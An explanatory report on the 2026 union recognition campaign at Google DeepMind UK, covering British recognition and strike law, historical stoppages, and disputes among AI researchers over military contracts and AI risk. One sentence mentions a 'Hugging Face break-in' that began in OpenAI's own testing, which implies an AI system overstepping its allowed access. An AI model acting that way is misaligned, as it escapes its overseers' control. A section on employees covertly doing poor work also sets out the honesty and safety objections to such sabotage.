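Before sending the letter, the CWU held a vote among its own members at DeepMind, and 98% backed the bid for recognition. Several news outlets misreported this as a vote of the whole workforce. Stan (2026), in The Next Web, reported that DeepMind's British staff had voted 98% in favour of joining the two unions, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) made a similar mistake. Google correctly replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", since nobody had asked the staff as a whole.

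The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of people who voted. In a workforce of 1,000, 98 supporters out of 100 voting members would be just under a tenth of staff, while 490 out of 500 would be almost half. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives no membership figure and mentions only "unprecedented numbers" of employees joining. The Financial Times' figure of 300 is the best public clue, but it is more than a year older than the vote and counts people who were seeking to join. Some of them may never have joined, or may since have left DeepMind.

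One would expect a nearly unanimous vote from people who had already joined a union. The result is good evidence that members supported the organisers, but very weak evidence of what everyone else thought. It also had no legal effect, because the CAC applies its own tests of support.

### Refusal, talks and an application

Google had ten working days to answer. On the last, 19 May, DeepMind's leaders wrote to John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology. They rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, a publicly funded service that helps employers and unions settle disputes. The CWU announced that workers were entering recognition talks, while most newspapers reported a refusal, and both accounts were accurate.

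The offer gave Google more time. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that it opened a period of 20 working days for negotiation, which the two sides could agree to extend, before the unions could apply to the CAC. The unions had good reason to accept, because a union that turns down Acas's help at this stage can lose its right to apply. Without an extension the period would have ended in mid-June. The unions applied on 12 November, almost five months later.

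Union access to Google staff changed that autumn, while the unions were still without recognition. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets unions into workplaces to recruit, and the CAC sets the terms if the two sides can't agree. Another union, Prospect, made a deal with Google that allows meetings in the company's offices but excludes DeepMind. According to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, a separate arrangement is expected for DeepMind because the CWU is seeking recognition there.

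The other was the lifelong ban on criticising the company, which Sofia Liguori had made public when she resigned. Dozens of DeepMind's British staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some posted an emoji of the number 1984, a reference to George Orwell's novel. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who leave. New recruits no longer have to agree not to criticise the company after they leave, but Google has not rewritten existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Staff won these concessions through publicity, without a recognised union. A union could press for the legal certainty they still lack, although, as with military work, Google would not have to negotiate over it.

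By 1 December the ballot had still not taken place. Two organisers told Steinhorn that they had chosen not to have a leader, partly in imitation of Serbia's student protesters. They described management as "timid" and reluctant to push hard against the union after Liguori's revelations, although it had earlier tried to persuade staff that unions were undemocratic. The only account of events inside the office comes from these organisers, who want the union to win.

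### How the CAC decides

The CAC received 76 applications for recognition in 2025–26, up from 63 the year before. It first checks that the employer has at least 21 workers, that the union is independent of the employer, and that at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit belong to the union, which means 100 members in a unit of 1,000. The CWU and Unite can add their members together, but must count anyone who belongs to both only once.

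Until April 2026, a union also had to show at this point that most of the unit would probably support recognition, so the earlier campaign at Google UK asked non-members to sign Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. The 2025 Act removed this test. A union with 100 members in a unit of 1,000 can now apply before it has persuaded the other workers. Ministers may also lower the 10% requirement to as little as 2%.

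Next, the two sides try to agree on who belongs in the bargaining unit. If they can't, the CAC decides, starting with whether the union's proposed unit is compatible with effective management. According to its annual report, the CAC decided the unit in 13 cases in 2025–26 and accepted the union's proposal in nine. Google has about 7,000 employees in Britain. If the CAC put them all in one unit, the DeepMind unions would need 700 members for their application even to proceed.

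The CAC can order recognition without a ballot only if more than half of the unit are union members. Even then, it must hold a ballot if it thinks a vote would be good for industrial relations, or if it has credible evidence that a significant number of members don't want the union to bargain for them. Everyone in the unit can vote in a ballot, whether or not they belong to a union. Under the 2025 Act, workers who join the unit after the application do not count, so employers can't dilute a union's support by hiring.

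To win, the union now needs only more "yes" votes than "no" votes. Previously, at least 40% of the whole unit also had to vote "yes". The table shows the effect in a unit of 1,000 workers.

| People who vote | "Yes" votes needed now | "Yes" votes needed before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 451 | 451 |
| 600 | 301 | 400 |
| 300 | 151 | 400, so the union could not win |

The change makes no difference when at least 800 people vote, but it matters a great deal when few do. A union could now win with the support of 15% of the staff. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they hope for a turnout above half. In an office of 1,200, that would mean at least 601 voters and at least 301 "yes" votes. A union that won with far fewer would have the same legal rights, but managers would know that most of their staff had not voted for it.

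Once a case reaches this stage, the union can also hold meetings with the workers who will vote. *Trade unions*, the law firm Hill Dickinson's summary of the government's plans for the new code of practice, describes one meeting every five working days, each lasting at least 45 minutes and usually held during working hours. Employers may not use threats or bribes to influence the result. They can continue ordinary management, including unrelated disciplinary cases, as long as they don't do it to disrupt the process.

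Access to workers doesn't guarantee their support. In May 2026, workers at an Apple shop rejected recognition by 71 votes to 17, according to the CAC. A union that loses generally can't apply again for much the same group of workers for three years, which is a reason not to rush to a vote with 100 members and an optimistic estimate of support. Given how long each stage usually takes, a vote at DeepMind is more likely in early 2027 than before Christmas.

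### Pay, hours and holidays

If the unions win recognition, Google will have to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays, but not over anything else unless it agrees to. The unions originally asked to bargain over those three subjects, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance were outside the scope of the request. None of the four demands in the May campaign concerns pay, hours or holidays.

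This is now Google's main legal argument against the organisers, according to Steinhorn. The organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff withdraw from work on automated killing or indiscriminate surveillance. Google can voluntarily agree to that, restore its old promise on weapons or set up an ethics body, but the CAC can't order it to discuss any of these.

Even on pay, recognition guarantees the union a negotiation but not a rise. If the two sides can't agree on how to bargain, the CAC sets a procedure, and a court can order either side to follow it. The union can then insist on a meeting and a reply to its claim.

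A recognised union has other rights that may help AI staff. The employer must disclose information that the union needs for bargaining, and consult it before large-scale redundancies. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. The duty to consult would apply if such claims led to mass dismissals. A recognised union can also appoint health and safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and must be consulted on risks to employees. But this law was written for dangers at work. A representative could investigate whether content reviewers were suffering psychological harm from what they had to read, but a concern that a model might help someone build a weapon would not give the representative a right to inspect it.

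A union could still offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse certain projects, and highly paid researchers can afford that better than most workers. Google would be free to refuse to discuss the offer, but it would have more reason to listen if it expected staff to leave otherwise. Steinhorn describes attrition as a major worry for DeepMind's human resources department.

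### When a strike would be lawful

British law allows strikes over more subjects than it requires employers to bargain about. A union can call a strike without being recognised, but it needs a trade dispute. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines this as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain listed matters, including terms and conditions of employment, the allocation of work, dismissal, discipline, and recognition itself. DeepMind's unions could therefore call a strike to obtain recognition, or over who has to do which work.

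The unions could not safely call a strike only to end Google's contracts with the Pentagon or the Israeli government. The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn* (1977), in which a broadcasting union threatened to stop a satellite transmission of football's FA Cup Final because it would reach viewers in apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute and blocked the action. But Lord Denning suggested that there might have been a trade dispute if the union had first asked the BBC for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

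This looks very much like what DeepMind's staff want, which is the right to refuse projects. But a union that follows Denning's suggestion must make the demand sincerely. In a shipping case five years later, *Universe Tankships v Monrovia*, Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer write its wishes into employment contracts. Parliament also tightened the definition of a trade dispute in 1982 by adding the words "wholly or mainly". The change affected telephone engineers a year later, after they refused to connect a private competitor, Mercury, to British Telecom's network. They said they feared for their jobs, but the Court of Appeal thought they were mainly campaigning against the government's policy of opening the industry to competition.

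A court would probably look at what DeepMind's staff had said from the start. The CWU announced its campaign as an attempt to end military use of Google's AI, and Google's lawyers would certainly quote that. The union would have a better case if it could name researchers whom Google had assigned to military work against their wishes. Many staff members' position is less clear, because they improve Gemini for every customer and the military uses the same model. A right to refuse military projects would hardly help them unless it also covered work on Gemini, and Google would be very unlikely to accept that.

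Before a strike, the union must ballot the members it expects to ask to strike, and more than half of those who vote must vote yes. The 1992 Act also required at least half of those entitled to vote to take part. The 2025 Act provides for that rule to end on a date ministers choose. Under the rule, a union with 400 members at DeepMind would need at least 200 to vote and, if exactly 200 did, 101 to vote yes. Without it, a few yes votes could be enough, though a strike by only a few people would achieve little.

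The union must tell Google about the ballot at least a week before it opens, and about the strike at least ten days before it starts, down from 14. A successful ballot now authorises action for 12 months, up from six. The proposed research strike also needs a ballot, with its own question on the voting paper. If the union makes a serious mistake in following these rules, Google can ask a court to stop the action.

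Strikers break their employment contracts and lose pay, but if the union has followed the rules, an employer can't fairly dismiss them for taking part. That protection used to expire after 12 weeks, but since February 2026 it has had no time limit. People who strike without their union's backing can lose this protection. British law also bans sympathy strikes, so the CWU could not call a strike of its members at another AI company to support DeepMind's staff.

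### The Lucas plan

Fifty years before DeepMind's staff asked for a say over military AI, workers at Lucas Aerospace, another British company, tried to change what their employer made. Lucas produced aircraft parts, and about half of its output went to military customers. It had been closing factories and cutting jobs. Its shop stewards, elected by union members to represent them at work, had formed a committee covering the company's sites and its several unions. In 1974 they met Tony Benn, the industry secretary, who encouraged them to draw up their own plan.

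The stewards asked their members what they could make with the skills and machines they already had. The plan they published in January 1976 had about 150 product ideas, including kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines, a hybrid car engine and a vehicle that could run on roads and rails. Hilary Wainwright and Dave Elliott tell the story in *The Lucas Plan* (1982). Management refused to negotiate over the plan. The company said it would keep to its existing business and deal with unions only through the established channels, which did not include the stewards' committee. National union officials were lukewarm about a committee they did not control, and the Labour government did not force the company to talk.

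The campaign helped delay some redundancies, and engineers built several prototypes outside the company, including the road-rail vehicle. Lucas Aerospace never adopted the plan. Mike Cooley, one of its best-known authors, lost his job there in 1981.

DeepMind's unions are trying to fix one of the weaknesses that defeated the Lucas stewards. If they win the ballot, Google won't be able to refuse to meet them on the grounds that they represent nobody. But Google could still answer, as Lucas did, that management decides what the company makes and whom it sells to, and statutory recognition would not change that.

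The Lucas stewards' members were at risk of losing their jobs, so the plan for new products was also a plan to keep people employed, and a strike against closures would clearly have been about jobs. DeepMind's staff face no such threat at present, which makes it easier for a court to treat their objection to weapons as political. But they have more leverage than the Lucas workers, whom the company was trying to get rid of, because DeepMind is anxious to keep its staff.

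The stewards also proposed what their employer should make instead, while the DeepMind campaign has mostly told Google what to stop doing. DeepMind staff could draw up a Lucas plan of their own, and Liguori's work on routing electricity would be an obvious project to include. Google could ignore the plan, but a list of worthwhile projects and the researchers willing to move to them would at least let managers weigh agreeing against losing those researchers.

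## Refusing work and striking

Google DeepMind's staff have asked for a contractual right to refuse projects. Employees can also refuse without one, at greater risk to their jobs. A company can continue a project despite a petition, but not if nobody will do the work. The pressure from a refusal therefore depends on how much work stops and whether anyone else can do it.

### Five ways to withhold work

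| Form | Cost to staff | Cost to the company | Chief risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one project | Low if managers agree to a transfer; otherwise discipline or dismissal | Small, unless everyone who can do the job refuses | Managers give the project to someone else |
| Open research strike | Some or all of their pay | A later next model, while current products keep earning | The company waits until strikers give up |
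| Full strike | All pay while it lasts | Research stops, and products soon become less reliable | Permanent replacement, where the law allows it |
| Threat of mass departure | Little if it works; jobs and unvested shares if it fails | Little beyond the concession if managers give in; otherwise much of the workforce | Managers don't believe the threat |
| Covert slow working | None until someone notices, then probably dismissal | Delays and faults that managers can't explain | Harm to users or to safety work |

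A small group can sometimes stop a project by itself. In 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between one customer's computers and everyone else's that some sensitive government work requires. Bloomberg reported that a senior executive, Urs Hölzle, then postponed the feature. But the engineers could not refuse on behalf of others, and Google later built air-gapped systems, which it now sells to governments.

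In an open research strike, staff continue to fix faults and serve customers, so the company keeps earning and the damage comes later. Anthropic has chosen to postpone pretraining its next system until at least January, which suggests that a company can bear a delay of several weeks. The law also protects people less if they do part of their job than if they stop altogether. American law generally doesn't protect partial strikes, and a British employer can withhold all of a partial striker's pay if it makes clear that it won't accept partial work.

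A full strike would include the engineers who keep the products running. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT "need continuous maintenance and people working on them". Outsiders don't know how long the products would run well without those people.

Strikers also need a demand that managers can meet. Workers who strike for a pay rise return to work when they get it. A researcher who refuses to make models stronger until safety research catches up might wait for years, and is in effect asking for a different job. Managers could more easily end a strike over one training run, or over the date when independent evaluators get access.

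### The strike that DeepMind staff discussed

The organisers at DeepMind raised the possibility of research strikes in May 2026, when they asked Google to recognise their unions. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff around the world were considering them. According to a newspaper report quoted by Obsolete, they planned to avoid detection by continuing with less important updates to Gemini.

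Secrecy would protect the strikers but remove most of the pressure, because managers who don't know about a strike have no reason to concede anything and might easily blame slow progress on something else. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months, which three DeepMind engineers attributed to Google's neglect of AI coding. There is no evidence that staff delayed the model on purpose, but a secret strike might have looked much the same from outside. The unions could not lawfully organise a secret strike, because they have to tell Google about the ballot and the strike in advance.

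By 1 December no strike had followed. There is no public record of employees at any frontier AI company stopping work together because they feared losing control of AI. The closest cases concern military contracts. The nine engineers refused to work on one feature, and Liguori staged her sick-out alone. American Google staff held sit-ins in 2024, and the company then fired about 50 people. Someone may have secretly worked slowly in protest, but an open strike would almost certainly have made the news.

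### The guards who did strike

Security guards at AI companies' offices went on strike in 2026 over pay and conditions. They protect the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Their union represents some 14,000 guards in California. Jones's *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (2026) reports that about 80 guards and union representatives gathered in San Francisco on 2 September to authorise the strike. Thousands walked out on 18 September, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026).

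The median guard in California earns $20.09 an hour. The union wanted a path to $30, and the contractors had offered an extra 65 cents over two years, according to World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*. A guard at Google's Mountain View campus said that on some nights one or two people had to cover 10 to 15 buildings. The union also accused the contractors of retaliation and bad-faith bargaining, and called the action an unfair-labour-practice strike. If those accusations are correct, the contractors can't permanently replace the strikers, which they could do if the strike were over pay alone.

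The dispute had already disrupted Anthropic in late August, when Allied Universal warned that its guards might strike. Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days, although the union said it had not threatened a strike on those dates. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* notes that employees had to be in the office only about a quarter of the time, so the disruption was probably slight.

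A contractor can replace a guard far more easily than Anthropic can replace a researcher, so researchers at the American AI companies have more individual bargaining power. But they have no organisation comparable to the union the guards already had. The guards were also negotiating a contract and wanted things that money could buy.

### OpenAI in November 2023

A threat by employees to leave en masse has worked once at a frontier AI company. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in response. Over the weekend, talks about bringing Altman back failed, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it would hire both men to run a new research unit.

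On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter. VentureBeat reported more than 500 signatures early on. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

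The signers demanded that the whole board resign, appoint two new independent directors, and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees", according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, though one sentence said only that they "may choose to resign". Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

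Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The staff did not get everything they asked for. Adam D'Angelo, another director who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. Altman agreed to an investigation and did not rejoin the board until the following March. Investors had also been pressing for Altman's return, so it was not due to the letter alone.

Microsoft's offer made the threat much more believable. Staff could leave together without risking unemployment, and Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. Business Insider reported the next month, citing unnamed employees, that hardly anyone had wanted to work at Microsoft. The board could not know that, and if it had tested the threat, the company might have lost nearly all its staff.

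Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their equity to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. If most of the staff had left, the equity might have become almost worthless, even for those who stayed. An employee therefore had less to gain by refusing to sign as more colleagues signed. The sale went ahead early in 2024.

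Social pressure is harder to measure. Business Insider's sources said that long-serving employees had phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. By Monday afternoon, so many had signed that anyone who held out risked being one of a few dozen people known not to have supported a chief executive who might soon be back. Many employees also liked Altman and were angry that the board had barely explained itself. We therefore can't infer from the 97% who signed how many would have backed him in a secret ballot.

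OpenAI's staff restored their chief executive and defeated a board whose job was to put the company's mission before its profits, but they did not ask for safer practices. A VentureBeat article called it ironic that a board so concerned with AI safety had provoked a revolt that probably left the company less safe.

Staff who made the same threat over safety would have fewer allies. In 2023, Altman, Microsoft and other investors all wanted what the signers wanted. If researchers threatened to leave unless their company stopped training a model, its executives and investors would probably oppose them, and the researchers' own shares might lose value if they succeeded. They would also struggle to find a rival that would hire all of them to work more slowly. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI together in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. This let them run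 a company more carefully, but it also added a competitor.

### Deliberately poor work

After OpenAI took over the Pentagon work that Anthropic had refused, an engineer argued on an internet forum that OpenAI's employees did not have to resign but should stop doing good work. The engineer reasoned that people owe no effort to a company that is behaving badly, and that it hardly matters if the company eventually fires them.

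Most of the objections were about honesty. Critics argued that colleagues assume everyone is trying to do the job, so a person who secretly isn't trying deceives them as well as the company. Such a person could resign instead. They also thought that people who did this would lose the trust of future employers and friends, who would worry about being deceived too. One defender replied that OpenAI had broken its side of the bargain first, because it had recruited people to a project meant to benefit humanity. Another said that doing only what the job requires might be justified, but distinguished this from lying or planting faults.

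There are also practical objections to deliberately doing poor work. An engineer who ignores a bug can't be sure whether it will delay a product or harm its users. Poor work on security or alignment could make a model more dangerous. An employee fired for bad work will struggle to show that the real reason was their views on safety, and the public will have less reason to believe their warnings. If managers discovered an organised effort, they would probably monitor all staff more closely, including potential whistleblowers.

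### Can the companies replace their researchers?

The strongest evidence that AI companies can't easily replace their staff is how much they pay them. Obsolete mentions pay packages worth a billion dollars, which no company would offer to someone it could easily replace. Steinhorn adds that AI changes so fast that new recruits' training may be out of date by the time they finish it. Everyone she interviewed supports the union, but Fortune also found that DeepMind was struggling to keep its top researchers.

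Such enormous offers go to only a few people. A company with 1,000 researchers might cope if 300 of them stopped work, but be unable to continue without the 12 who alone knew how to manage its largest training runs. Scott Alexander's proposal for a joint threat to resign relies on people like these. They are also likely to have the most shares and the easiest access to executives, which gives them less reason to join a strike.

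Competition makes a strike at one company more powerful but less useful for slowing AI. If OpenAI's researchers stopped work, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google, so OpenAI's managers would be under pressure to settle quickly. But the rivals' researchers would keep working, and some customers might never come back. A rival can also take over a single contract, as Palantir did with Project Maven after Google gave it up, according to Obsolete.

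Owning shares also discourages staff from striking, especially shortly before they are allowed to sell. Many staff at Anthropic will be allowed to sell after the company's annual results. A company can also offer more shares to people who keep working.

AI also does a growing part of the research. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

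The companies reported all these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. The figures don't show that either could do without its staff. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

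Partial automation can make a strike much easier to break. Suppose building a model takes the work of 100 people, and AI then learns to do 80% of it. If the company still employs all 100 and 80 of them strike, the other 20 can finish the model, provided they have the right skills. Before automation, the same strike would have stopped most of the work. If the company keeps only the 20 people it needs, a strike by all of them stops the work, as a strike by all 100 would have before.

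At present, an AI company probably could not replace most of its researchers quickly, but it could survive a strike by a minority, especially if its most important people kept working. If the companies' figures are even roughly right, the number of people needed for an effective strike is rising.

### The MIT research stoppage of 1969

Scientists in America have stopped research in protest before. In late 1968, during the Vietnam War, physics graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed stopping research for a day to protest against the misuse of science. About 50 faculty members supported them and called for research to turn away from weapons and towards social and environmental problems. On 4 March 1969, many students and academics left their laboratories to attend talks and debates, while others kept working. Scientists at other universities held similar events.

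The stoppage was mainly symbolic. One lost day did no serious damage to anyone's research, and MIT did not punish participants. But it helped create a lasting organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which faculty members founded while preparing for the stoppage. MIT's military research continued. After larger protests that autumn, the university decided in 1970 to separate from the laboratory where its engineers designed missile guidance systems. The laboratory, now called Draper, became independent in 1973 and continued to design them.

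AI researchers could copy the one-day format with fairly little sacrifice. It would not delay a model much, but it would show staff how many colleagues were willing to stop work openly, which nobody currently knows. An employer would find it harder to dismiss several hundred people for attending a day of talks than one person for refusing an assignment.

### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

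American air traffic controllers had much more immediate power than MIT's scientists. New controllers took years to train, and airlines could not fly without them. On 3 August 1981, nearly 13,000 controllers walked out, demanding higher pay and a shorter working week. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. He then dismissed the more than 11,000 who had not, and the government barred them from reapplying for their old jobs until 1993.

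The government had prepared for the strike. It cut the number of flights and kept the rest going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had refused to join. The strikers were right that they were hard to replace, and rebuilding the workforce took years, but they wrongly assumed this would stop the government from replacing them. Joseph McCartin tells the story in *Collision Course* (2011).

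The air traffic controllers were also breaking the law, because striking against the federal government was a crime and they had to swear not to do it. Their union lost its recognition in October 1981. MIT's academics had not broken any such law, but they could not count on federal labour law to protect them either, because the National Labor Relations Board did not take cases from private nonprofit universities until 1970. They relied on the university's tolerance and, if they were senior enough, on tenure. Researchers at AI companies are better off than either group because they can legally strike and have some protection from dismissal, though how much depends on the country and the grievance.

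An AI company would also find it harder to wait than the government did. Air passengers had no other control system to use, and the dismissed controllers had few other employers who needed their skills. If an AI company dismissed most of its researchers, its competitors would probably hire them within weeks. But the company could copy the government's reduced timetable by dropping its less important projects and putting managers, non-strikers and AI agents to work on its next model.

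## How a shared grievance divides the staff

A stoppage works only while enough people stay out, and people who walk out together may want different things. Organisers usually unite them around a narrow demand they can all support. Their differences emerge later, when somebody proposes a bolder step or management grants part of what the staff asked for.

### Sixty who want one thing, forty who want two

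Suppose 100 researchers stop work. All of them want protection for whistleblowers. Sixty would be content with that, while the other 40 also want outside audits of every model before release. The company can carry on only if fewer than 50 stay out.

If 60 employees stopped work to get whistleblower protection and 40 to get audits, they would look united to an outsider on the first day. Once management agrees to protect whistleblowers, the group splits without anyone changing their mind or breaking a promise. The 60 have what they wanted and go back to work. The 40 stay out, but the company can manage without them, so they don't get their audits.

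To divide the staff, management has to choose the right concession. If it had offered audits but refused to protect whistleblowers, everyone would have stayed out. Management therefore gains a lot from knowing what its staff would settle for, and it may find out if they discuss this in an office channel.

The 40 could ask everyone to promise beforehand not to return until management grants both demands. A promise to follow a majority vote wouldn't be enough, because the 60 would vote to accept the first offer. With the stricter promise, the stoppage survives that offer if 10 of the 60 keep their word, since 40 and 10 make 50. But each of the 60 would prefer that ten others stay out instead.

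It is also unclear why the 60 would agree, since in this example they can stop the company on their own. If it took 70 people, they would need at least 10 of the 40, who could demand the promise in return for joining. So the people who want more should seek such an agreement before the stoppage begins, and they will probably get it only if the others can't win without them. The promise is also risky for the 60, because if management would rather lose its researchers for months than accept audits, the 60 give up protection they could have had almost at once.

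Real workforces are more complicated, because some people are much harder to replace than others. But British sailors divided in much the same way in 1797, when the fleet at Spithead settled and the crews at the Nore held out for more.

### Limits on weapons, or no military work

Researchers at frontier AI companies haven't yet held a joint stoppage, but Google's contract with the Pentagon shows how a concession might divide the people taking part in one. The contract allows any lawful government use but restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The wording is close to the two limits that staff at Google and OpenAI had asked for in February. Someone who trusted it could accept the contract, but it wouldn't satisfy those who had asked Google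 to refuse all classified work.

Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, didn't trust the wording. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have "no right to control or veto" how the Pentagon used its AI. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, had already tried to get stronger terms. His *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a 25-page proposal of contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he meant as a counteroffer to the Pentagon. Demis Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer, and Google signed a few weeks later. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 at night, and he later resigned.

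Turner was proposing terms on which Google could work with the Pentagon, while Sofia Liguori objected to the work itself. She thinks most of her former colleagues at DeepMind support the narrow limits on weapons and surveillance, but that military use in general is "a much more debated topic" there. According to HR NEWS, she said many of them believe the West must defend itself against Russia and China. Others distrust the Pentagon in particular. Union supporters cited the "capricious Iran war" and the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic as reasons not to treat it as a responsible partner, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Some of them might accept a contract with a different government.

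An older survey fits Liguori's account. Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The respondents overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. They had published at leading conferences and many did not work for AI companies, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion at DeepMind. If staff there hold similar views, Google could satisfy many of its critics by strengthening two clauses, and those who want no military work at all would lose most of their allies.

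### Rogue models and human choices

Liguori's disagreement with people who fear losing control of AI is largely about blame. She said in Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026) that focusing on models' capabilities and on agents "going rogue" draws attention away from "a specific human choice", which is to put AI into military and other systems without firm limits. In her view, this lets leaders escape blame. An executive can sound responsible by warning about future AI while selling current systems to an army.

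People who fear loss of control have a partial answer to Liguori, though they weren't replying to her. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that there are many reasons to be cynical about the chief executives, but that they sincerely believe they may lose control of the technology. This answers the charge that the warnings are fake, but it doesn't quite answer Liguori, because a sincere executive can still avoid responsibility for a contract.

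A stronger reply is that the people who resign over loss of control also blame human choices. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at DeepMind until September, urged companies to slow their race, be more open and coordinate on a pace that society can absorb, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google the same month, called the pursuit of superintelligence "inherently irresponsible" in a post quoted by Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*. Both men were criticising executives' decisions. Limits on customers also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own testing.

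*don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, argues that people can distrust AI executives and still fear the technology. Several of the people who resigned seem to agree. Turner left over the Pentagon contract, but he also puts the chance of AI doom at 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Kirsch said in September that he was worried AI would kill everyone, and a month later he criticised Google's military work. Liguori signed the July letter, and she called racing to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" in her resignation letter, quoted in Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

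The two camps overlap a good deal, but they divide over what to ask for. O'Callahan worked on tools for designing chips, and his team wanted to make AI cheaper and faster. He found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that didn't speed up AI. DeepMind's union wants a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which would have helped him only if it covered work that speeds up AI and Google had another place for him. A six-month delay of Google's next model would have pleased him more, but it would not have changed the Pentagon contract.

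### Slowing down or stopping, and who should do it

People who want to stop AI development and people who only want the option of slowing it could both sign the July letter. Protesters outside the companies' San Francisco offices have made less cautious demands. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office in 2025, organises them under the name Stop the AI Race. The table compares their demands with the letter's.

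| Date in 2026 | People | Demand | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | About 400 marchers | A public promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same | Company heads |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | Support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing | US government |
| 17 September | Dozens of marchers | A pause until there are stronger safeguards and international rules; a treaty to limit AI's capabilities | Companies and governments |
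| 14 November | About 150 protesters | A treaty between the US and China that bans superintelligence | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping |

The July marchers had very different worries, including extinction, rents, job cuts and the environment, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Trazzi's demand for a conditional promise was clever because it answered the usual excuse that a company can't stop alone. But an executive can make such a promise without expecting to keep it. Hassabis replied "I think so" when he was asked about a collective pause in January.

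By 14 November Trazzi's group was asking for much more than the employees had in July. A government could meet the July request by funding research into how countries might check the size of each other's training runs, and no company would have to change what it does. A treaty banning superintelligence would forbid something that several frontier AI companies are openly trying to build. Staff who liked the July letter because it committed them to nothing would have to decide whether to support a ban, and many of them own shares whose price depends on the goal of building superintelligence.

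The letter and the November protest were both aimed at governments. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the protest, explained why in an AFP report carried by enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, arguing that a company or country that slows down alone falls behind. His reasoning is sound, but it depends on a government that wants to act. Asked about tighter controls soon after the July letter appeared, Trump said he wanted to be careful but did not "want to restrict them from doing great work", because America had to stay ahead of China (quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*). Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that Trazzi himself said in September that industry leaders had asked Washington for regulation and been rebuffed.

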